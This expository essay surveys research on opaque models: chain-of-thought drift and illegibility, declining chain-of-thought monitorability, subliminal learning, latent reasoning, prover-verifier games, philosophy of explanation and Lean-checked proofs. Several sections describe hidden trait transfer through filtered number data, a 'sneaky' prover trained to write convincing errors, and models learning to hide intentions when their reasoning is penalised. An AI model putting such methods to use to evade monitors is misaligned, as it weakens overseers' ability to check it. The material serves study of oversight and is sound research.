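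Testing can show that a label is inadequate, but it can't supply the missing concept. People may have to coin a new word for it, or learn it from examples.

For a protein model, scientists can also check a description against the proteins. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation of a model can support scientific knowledge if researchers state its limits and test what it implies about the world. Biologists could alter the amino acids where an unmatched feature is active and measure whether the protein still works. If it stopped working, they would have learned something about the protein, even if the label poorly described what ESM-2 computes.

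## Machine-written text that people cannot fully read

People can read a language model's text without the special tools they need to read its activations, but they may not understand everything in it. Before answering a hard question, most current models write a *chain of thought*, working that can run to thousands of words. People who want to check an answer or learn from it often start there. This working can be hard to follow, and even a plain list of numbers written by a model can carry information that no reader would find.

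### Why readable working can decay

Models learn to write long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and the training program makes whatever led to a high score more likely. For mathematics, the program often checks only the final answer and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An attempt that reads "six boxes of twelve eggs make 72" and one that reads "box six egg twelve ok 72" both earn 1 point, so training doesn't favour either.

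Researchers at Facebook ran into this problem early, with programs they built to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*). The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised to win more points. When both programs learned from this practice, their wording drifted away from human English. The researchers therefore kept one program fixed as an imitator of people. They trained the other to win points, but used every fifth update to train it to imitate people. This second program still learned to negotiate, averaging 7.1 points to the imitator's 4.2.

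Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, describes negotiating programs at Facebook that wrote lines like "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have the rest". The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people, and they carried on with the research. This account corrects a popular legend that Facebook shut the programs down out of fear when they invented a secret language.

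Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned the argument about rewards into theorems. They define a model's drift as

drift = average over questions x of D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P is the probability that people would write a particular working and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if P and π match and grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. Sullivan and Koller proved that training a model to imitate a fixed body of text puts an upper limit on drift, but rewarding only the answer does not. They also proved that whatever limit researchers set on drift, a looser one would allow a higher reward.

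This last theorem sounds more alarming than it is, because the measure covers the answer as well as the working. Suppose everyone writes the same working for some question, but only 60 per cent of people then give the right answer. A model that writes this working word for word and is right 99 per cent of the time has a drift of

0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18

If the model is right 99.99 per cent of the time, its drift is about 3.01, although its working is as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people usually get a task wrong, and a model writes human-like working but then gives right answers, the working must have changed its meaning. That is plausible for such tasks, but not for a model that just makes fewer slips than people do.

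In the experiments, drift appeared mainly when a task was new to the model, so that training could not just draw out an existing ability. Separate training runs on the same data drifted in different ways. One small model began to confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, an error that is harder to notice than bad grammar.

### Illegible chains of thought

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose looked for unreadable reasoning in leading models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito report in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) that Jose used another language model to find meaningless text. Some chains of thought contained apparent nonsense in the middle of valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that the models did considerably worse when Jose removed the nonsense.

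The unreadable parts therefore helped the models, but they may not have a translatable meaning. A network does another round of calculation for every word it writes, so deleting words also removes calculation. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Either phrase might be shorthand for a step in the argument, or it might only have given the network more rounds of calculation.

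Making a model's working easier to read can lower its performance. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English in its working. When its developers added a penalty for this, the text became easier to read but the model performed worse. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, takes a less worried view. It compares the odd passages in models' working to private notes in a shorthand that has evolved over time, and argues that companies have good reason to train this style away as long as it is less efficient than English.

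In newer models, the main problem seems to be that the written reasoning leaves more out. OpenAI once described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that people and programs were substantially less able to monitor the model through its chain of thought (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it found the text still legible. These findings come mostly from the companies' private tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them or compare the models directly.

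*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra does elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. Mathematicians do the same when they write for colleagues. But a reader who needs the missing steps won't find them in the text, even if every sentence is clear.

A model's written reasoning may not show which steps mattered, even when it is complete and readable. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each step and had the model finish from each point 50 times. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of attempts that reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the share, but the second raised it from about 52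 to 94 per cent. Language models that read the reasoning could identify the important steps only somewhat better than a simple baseline.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Text can also carry information when it has no apparent subject. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

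Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with other animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They asked the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550", kept only the replies made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of them. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. In the most successful wolf version that used the model's standard opening instruction, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

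The numbers showed no sign of the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the teachers' output, and that none of their methods identified the hidden trait.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the result: under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs changes its weights in a direction aligned with the change that gave the teacher its trait.

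An invented model with two weights shows how this can happen. Measured as changes from the shared starting point, let

owl score = w₁ + w₂ and number output = 2w₁ − w₂

Both weights contribute equally to the owl score, so training the teacher to like owls raises each by 0.1. As a side effect, its number output rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The student's training data reflect only this change in the number output. Training the student to match it moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the number output, the first by 0.04 and the second by −0.02, which raises that output by 2 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.1. This also raises the student's owl score by 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02.

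In a model with a different starting point, the number output might be w₂ − 2w₁. The same numbers would then change the weights by −0.04 and 0.02 and *lower* the owl score. With a shared starting point and small enough steps, the student's change can't go against the teacher's, though it can be at right angles to it. This guarantee doesn't cover the size of the effect.

In practice, the effect is much stronger when the models share a base model, but it can occur without one. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97 per cent of trials, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those trials. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on text in different orders, this happened in 19 per cent of trials, with a median gain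 of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects.

Researchers have partly worked out the mechanism. Blank and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations mostly along one direction, and that the student learns a closely aligned shift. When they undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared.

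The link between the animal and the numbers seems to be accidental. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". Subliminal learning still occurs without such pairs, so they can't be the whole explanation. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened any meaningful link.

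Part of the signal is in how often each number occurs, which a person could count. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in Pythia models, though only 5 to 36 per cent did in another family. But a person could not tell from the counts that the numbers promote a preference for owls, because that connection exists only inside a particular model. People therefore could not learn to translate the numbers as they might a secret language. The data can change what a model prefers even when a filter has correctly verified that they never mention owls.

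Subliminal learning is also fragile. The wolf figure fell from 50.4 per cent to 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues left out the model's standard opening instruction during the test. They attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by adjusting all the weights of a small model. A trait can even pass between models without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model with a hidden preference only scored a student's outputs, and the student acquired the preference in 17 of 48 set-ups.

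### Reasoning in activations

A chain of thought forces a model to put its reasoning into words. At each step, the network computes a list of thousands of numbers, uses it to choose one word, and takes that word as its next input. In *latent reasoning*, the network skips the word and takes the activation itself as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the loop as

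hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where F is the network, x is the question, and hₜ is the activation at step t. The function g either leaves this activation unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of steps, the model goes back to writing words.

Suppose a model is solving a maze and scores left slightly higher than right. If it reasons in words, it has to write one or the other, but an activation can hold a mixture, such as 0.55 of the direction for "left" plus 0.45 of the direction for "right". According to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), Coconut, an early system that reasons in activations, can represent several possible next moves in its reasoning steps at once. Another system, Huginn, does its extra reasoning by passing activations through the same block of layers repeatedly.

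When a model reasons in latent steps instead of words, people have no written reasoning to read. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) notes that people can't write out correct latent steps for a model to copy, and proposes training the model to put its own steps into words. The model's account might be as wrong as Claude's description of how it adds, so researchers would need to test it without relying on the words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers alter the latent steps and see whether the output changes as predicted.

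As of November 2026, no company had confirmed using latent reasoning in a leading model, according to Davies and Bearman. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra passes activations through its layers in a loop, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. A looped model can still write a chain of thought but needs it less. A loop would fit the finding that Astra works out elementary steps internally, but so would an ordinary network that had become better at doing several steps at once.

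### Prover-verifier games

If rewarding only correct answers makes a model's text harder to read, one remedy is to reward readability too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

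The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. They divide the problems, whose answers are known, into one half for each model.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
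4. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data, train a fresh verifier on them, and start another round.

If a solution scores above the average for its batch, its reward is the margin when it suits the prover's role and minus the margin when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose three helpful solutions score 2 above the average, 1 above it and 3 below it, and only the second is incorrect. Their rewards are 2, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but gets the same reward as the incorrect one because the verifier rated it less convincing than average.

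Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before the game, and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for accuracy, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

In a pilot study with design flaws, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. The result suggests that the small verifier and people miss similar errors, which is why the method can work for people. It also means the game produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes.

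A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The method needs problems with known answers, so it does not directly apply to unsolved questions.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could reason in any form while another rewrites the result for readers. This might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write legibly, and it would leave the original reasoning unchanged. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in a chain of thought can lead a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

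### Easy to check and explained

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of the model. A legible solution lets readers verify a result, however the model reached it. But a solution that is easy to check may not show why the result holds.

For example, the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check it by multiplying. The equation 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) proves the same thing and shows a way to find the factors. A reader can apply the same method to 9,991, which is 100² − 3² and therefore 97 × 103, and can see that the search for suitable squares will take longer when the factors are far apart. A verifier could accept either proof, and the game's reward does not favour the one that readers can learn more from.

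In school mathematics, checking an answer usually also explains it. If six boxes hold twelve eggs each, multiplying six by twelve both confirms the total and shows why it is correct. In harder material, a check can more easily confirm a result without explaining it, most of all when a proof is released only as code.

The contractors only had to judge solutions, so their results measure verification. Roytburg and colleagues built on the prover-verifier game with a test that comes closer to measuring explanation. They gave a weak language model the beginning of a stronger model's working and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with increasingly long beginnings and averaged the weak model's accuracy. The working scores well if it helps a less capable reader early on, and badly if it leaves out steps the reader needs.

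Among 12 open models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in how much its working helped weaker readers. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also one of the four most accurate, ranked first, though its working was long and repetitive. Over all 84,396 chains of thought, more accurate models tended to write less helpful working, but the correlation was only −0.39. A capable model can therefore write working that weaker readers can use. However, the readers were small language models finishing the same problem, so the test doesn't show whether a person could use the working to solve a new one.

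## Scientific predictions from models nobody can follow

A language model writes text that a reader can try to follow, but many scientific models return only an answer, such as the probability that a patient will develop diabetes. Doctors can check these answers against what later happens, but they also want to know why some patients fall ill. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that nobody understands can help explain this.

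The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model can help people understand a phenomenon even if they can't follow how the model works. In her view, opacity rarely prevents understanding, and the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing people want to understand.

### Link uncertainty

She starts with a model that has no hidden parts. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them are like it (37.5 per cent) and moves if only two are (25 per cent). After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needed most of its neighbours to be of its own kind.

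Schelling showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences, an account philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To explain why any real city was segregated, he would also have needed evidence that such preferences affect where people actually move. Researchers published limited evidence of this only many years later. The difficulty was getting this evidence, since everyone had understood the model's rules from the start.

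Sullivan then argues that not knowing a model's inner steps is often harmless. A climate program might need to compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It can work down from 7 or up from 1, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which. But she accepts that someone who knew only that mixed boards go into Schelling's model and segregated boards come out would learn very little about segregation. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because builders know how they trained and tested their networks. Builders can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer.

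### Three equally opaque networks

To show that the link matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

One network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is dangerous, so they can use the network to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy and can investigate any new visual pattern it detects. The training photographs mostly showed white skin, so what doctors learn from it applies only to some patients.

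Another network, developed using photographs of white Americans from dating websites, guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified which was which 91 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 83 per cent. The developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which are unrelated to those hormones. Even accurate guesses from this network are therefore extremely weak evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

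Deep Patient is a neural network that predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, where it was 15 per cent more accurate than rival methods. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test does little to distinguish patients at risk. If so, the network's predictions were partly based on doctors' decisions rather than the causes of disease.

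The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare networks with equally good links and different degrees of opacity.

### Can people check the link without looking inside?

Other philosophers have replied that explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens, requires more insight into neural networks than anyone now has. They reject the comparison with the climate program because people know exactly which function that program should compute, whichever way it multiplies, while nobody has such a description of what a trained network computes. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images (a 237-digit number), and a standard collection of handwritten numerals of that size contains only 70,000.

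These critics also think saliency maps reveal less than Sullivan believes. A map shows what mattered for one picture, and a very similar picture may produce a different map. Some methods produce much the same map after researchers scramble the network's weights, so those maps can hardly reflect what the network learned.

Their best argument is that link uncertainty and opacity can't be fully separated. Suppose photographs of cancerous moles more often include a ruler, because doctors measure the moles that worry them. A network could then do well by detecting rulers. The medical evidence about the appearance of moles would still be strong, but it would not apply to this network. To find that out, someone has to learn what the network responds to, so reducing link uncertainty involves understanding the model a little better.

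In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), Sullivan answers a related objection from Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. She agrees that people sometimes need to know which features a model relies on. How much they need to know depends on what they want to understand, and they can learn most of it from outside, by comparing the model with other models and with the world. Covering the rulers and running the network again would be a check of this kind.

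The pneumonia records described earlier are a good test of this reply. Sullivan says the network trained on them had found a real link to the risk of death under the hospital's existing treatment, but doctors wanted to know whom to treat. She would count the rule-based model that revealed the problem as an outside check. But that model revealed the problem only because people could read it, so some part of the process still had to be legible.

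She also says that a model need not contain an explanation. It can suggest possible causes, which researchers then investigate. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that people understand a disease through the network, but it is weaker, because people still have to find the explanation.

### Patterns without mechanisms

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks even this overstates what such models explain. She questions the analogy with toy models like Schelling's. A network trained on real data has already found a dependence between things in the world, such as a test result and a later illness. People don't know what causes that dependence, a gap Jensen calls *mechanism uncertainty*. She proposes treating these networks as *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity but not its cause. A tide table compiled from past tides would be a simple example,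 since sailors can rely on it without knowing about the Moon's gravity.

*Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) makes the same comparison. It concludes that people can build machine learning models while mostly ignoring the theory of the field they are working in, though some theory still gets into the model. This helps explain why one method can move easily between sciences, and why its success in one of them may add little to that science's theories.

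Protein structure prediction fits Jensen's account well. AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. In a 2020 contest on structures that had not yet been published, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. It draws partly on related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. This helps predict the final shape, but it doesn't show the order in which the chain folds or the forces that guide it. Biologists can use a predicted shape to understand why a drug fits into a protein without learning how the protein folded.

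Jensen's account works less well for the network that classifies faces. People on dating websites choose their photographs carefully, so the pattern might not hold for passport photographs of the same people. The regularity itself is therefore in doubt, as well as its causes. A model can have link uncertainty, mechanism uncertainty, or both.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses is the classic example of a phenomenological model. It was enough to predict where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

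Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

The researchers then trained the network further, to output the force on a planet. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. Newton's law is

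F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A planet's own mass can't be worked out from its orbit around a much heavier sun, because light and heavy planets follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training. After that, only the distance changed along an orbit.

They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was

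F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula does not include distance, so it predicts the same force if a planet moves twice as far from its sun, whereas Newton's law predicts a quarter of the force. Two of the other four formulas also leave out distance.

The search program did not cause the failure, since it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. This comparison slightly disadvantages the network, which received only positions. But the network also failed on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does depend on both masses.

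The experiment shows how the network extended its learning to a new task, which is not quite the same as showing what it encodes. Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn by training networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to output the position on the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network trained only to predict moves doesn't need to track anything about the board beyond which moves are legal.

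### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of numbers, random at the start. The lists for neighbouring intervals were therefore initially as unrelated as those for distant ones, and training brought them together only imperfectly. A network without a good map of space can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

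Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then probed the activations for the forces and for the measurements of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Two positions are enough to use Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

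next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). In a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A network that receives only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this pull, but with a hundred positions it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

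The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because small errors in single positions affect a fitted ellipse less. Researchers who selected networks by accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the one that resembled Kepler's model over the one that resembled Newton's.

This success depended on knowing the answer in advance. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they found the forces because they probed for them. With an undiscovered law, nobody could be sure which restriction to impose or which quantity to look for.

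Tyler McCormick (2026) points out in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships in the data. Accurate predictions, even with a coherent explanation, are therefore not enough to show that a model has found the right mechanism.

The orbit experiment is a problem for Sullivan if a good link is supposed to be enough for explanation, because the evidence connecting the transformer to the orbits was excellent, yet the experiment produced no account of gravity. Jensen's category fits better, but it doesn't distinguish the transformer from Kepler's ellipses, which also describe orbits without explaining them. Newton could derive the ellipses from his law because Kepler had stated them in a form that people could reason about. Nobody can do the same with the transformer's 109 million weights,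 so its opacity makes it harder to get from the pattern to an explanation.

### Epistemic control

When scientists can't follow a model, they may also lose control over their own methods. Ratti calls this control *epistemic control*, which comes in degrees, and divides it into two conditions. *Tracking* means that a method conforms to the standards of the field, and *tracing* means that scientists can work out how it reached its result. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction have both, because they can compare every step with accepted benchmarks and reconstruct how the result came about.

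Tracing is difficult when a network constructs its own quantities from brain scans, because psychiatrists can't tell whether its combinations of pixels reflect anything that matters in their field. Tracking fails when a network uses a shortcut, such as recognising cancer from a non-medical mark someone left on the images.

As Ratti pointed out in reply to Humphreys, people still choose a model's standard of success, which includes deciding which mistakes are worse. Suppose a set of tissue samples contains 80 tumours, and a program labels 50 samples as tumours, 40 of them correctly. Four fifths of the samples it labels as tumours are tumours, but it misses half the tumours in the set. Someone has to decide whether finding more tumours is worth more false alarms, and the answer depends on what happens to patients after each kind of mistake.

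Ratti also describes a subtler loss of control. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, or accounts of which molecules do what and in what order. The best machine learning models of cancer are good at sorting tumours into types, but they use so many quantities that nobody can turn them into a mechanism. Adopting these models therefore pushes biologists towards classification and away from explanation. They may keep control of their work partly by giving up on explanation, which the models can't provide. This weakens Ratti's reply to Humphreys, because biologists could meet all their field's standards after lowering their aims without acknowledging it.

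### Detectors designed by software

A machine can also produce something that experts can explain afterwards. LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space that spread from events such as black hole collisions. It splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and recombines the returning light. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts, which changes how the two beams combine.

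Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, had a computer search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, far too many to try one by one. The researchers described all the layouts with one adjustable grid, in which each cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the program could change the layout by changing numbers, such as how much light each mirror lets through. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 of these adjustable numbers.

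The program, Urania, started from thousands of settings, many of them random, and adjusted each one to improve the detector's sensitivity in an established simulator. It also removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. They first adjusted Voyager's settings for each target, so any improvement had to come from a new layout.

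| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59 designs, though Krenn and colleagues also give the total as 50. The best neutron star design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away. That covers about 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space, so the detector should record about 69 times as many events.

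To find out why the designs worked, the researchers then simplified three of them by hand and explained their main principles. The general-purpose design shines two 36-watt lasers into the arms from the far ends, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The two lasers are in opposite phase and a mirror sits across one of the two outputs, so the laser light cancels at the other output while the signals from the arms add up.

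Some mirrors in the supernova design weigh only ten grams, so the pressure of the light can move them. To find out what this movement did, the researchers gave the mirrors infinite mass in the simulator and compared the two versions. The moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly. The researchers recognised this as a new form of the "optical spring", an effect they already knew from LIGO. They could now say what would happen if the mirrors were heavier, which is part of understanding why the design works.

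The explanations have gaps. The neutron star design was the least intuitive of the three, and the simplified version that the researchers explained was only half as sensitive as the original. Their explanation doesn't account for the difference. The other designs went into a public collection, where the researchers hope others will find new ideas.

The evidence for the gains also comes from simulation, which can miss problems. The simplified designs at first had far too much noise from heat, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer distances between some mirrors. When they measured sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania often produced useless designs that responded only at those exact frequencies.

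This case supports Sullivan better than her own examples do. Physicists came to understand the designs without following Urania's 1.5 million hours of calculation. They could do so because every part was a laser, a mirror or another familiar component, and they already had a theory of how such parts affect light. The designs contained no unfamiliar quantities like those inside a neural network.

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) later added a neural network to the search. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, they trained it to imitate the slow simulator, and within hours it helped them find better designs than the older method found in five days. Physicists can trust a design without understanding the network, because they can run the design through the original simulator.

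### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may also believe they understand more than they do. These scientists may overestimate how deeply they can explain something, or think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. They may also treat AI as objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data.

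The worry about hypotheses is similar to Ratti's worry about biology. If the members of a laboratory stop asking about mechanisms because their models can't address them, they may eventually forget that they stopped asking.

Messeri and Crockett argued that accurate AI predictions could give scientists false confidence in their own understanding. The argument draws on psychological experiments in which people typically rate how well they understand an everyday object such as a zip, try to explain step by step how it works, and then lower their rating. This is plausible, but the experiments mostly involved members of the public and ordinary objects.

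Direct evidence that scientists make this mistake with AI is still scarce. Some cases suggest it. For example, researchers treated accurate guesses from dating photographs as support for a theory about hormones, and a university announced "alternative physics" after a program recoded the motion of a pendulum. In these cases people claimed too much, but they might have done so for publicity or out of enthusiasm, and nobody measured what they believed they understood.

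Researchers could test scientists the way they tested people on the zip. They could show physicists the orbit transformer's accurate predictions and ask them to rate how well they understand what it has learned about gravity. The physicists would then predict what force it would give for a planet twice as far from its sun, see the transformer's answer, and rate their understanding again.

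## Proofs that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

A correct proof settles a theorem for all cases, whereas a scientific model that has been right about every case so far can be wrong about the next. Until recently, mathematicians usually checked a proof by reading it, and so learned something about why the theorem holds. Computers can now do the checking alone. In November 2026 they confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, although no person had read it through.

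### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that has already passed these checks. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI systems let mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean.

The sum of two even numbers is even. That is, if m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c. A proof of this theorem has to supply c, which is a + b, and a reason why 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is the distributive law. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that a + b is a whole number and that the distributive law, applied to 2, a and b, gives this equation. If the proof gave a × b as c instead, the kernel would reject it. The kernel runs the same check whether a student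 or a language model wrote the proof.

Longer proofs are chains of such steps. They rest on results already in the library and ultimately on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the proof's author, and the kernel is simple enough that several people have written their own versions in other programming languages.

### Buzzard's four questions

A Lean check can still mislead people who don't know exactly what passed it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by a machine, on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

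1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in words?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Machine-written proofs can be so large that they are hard to compile. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

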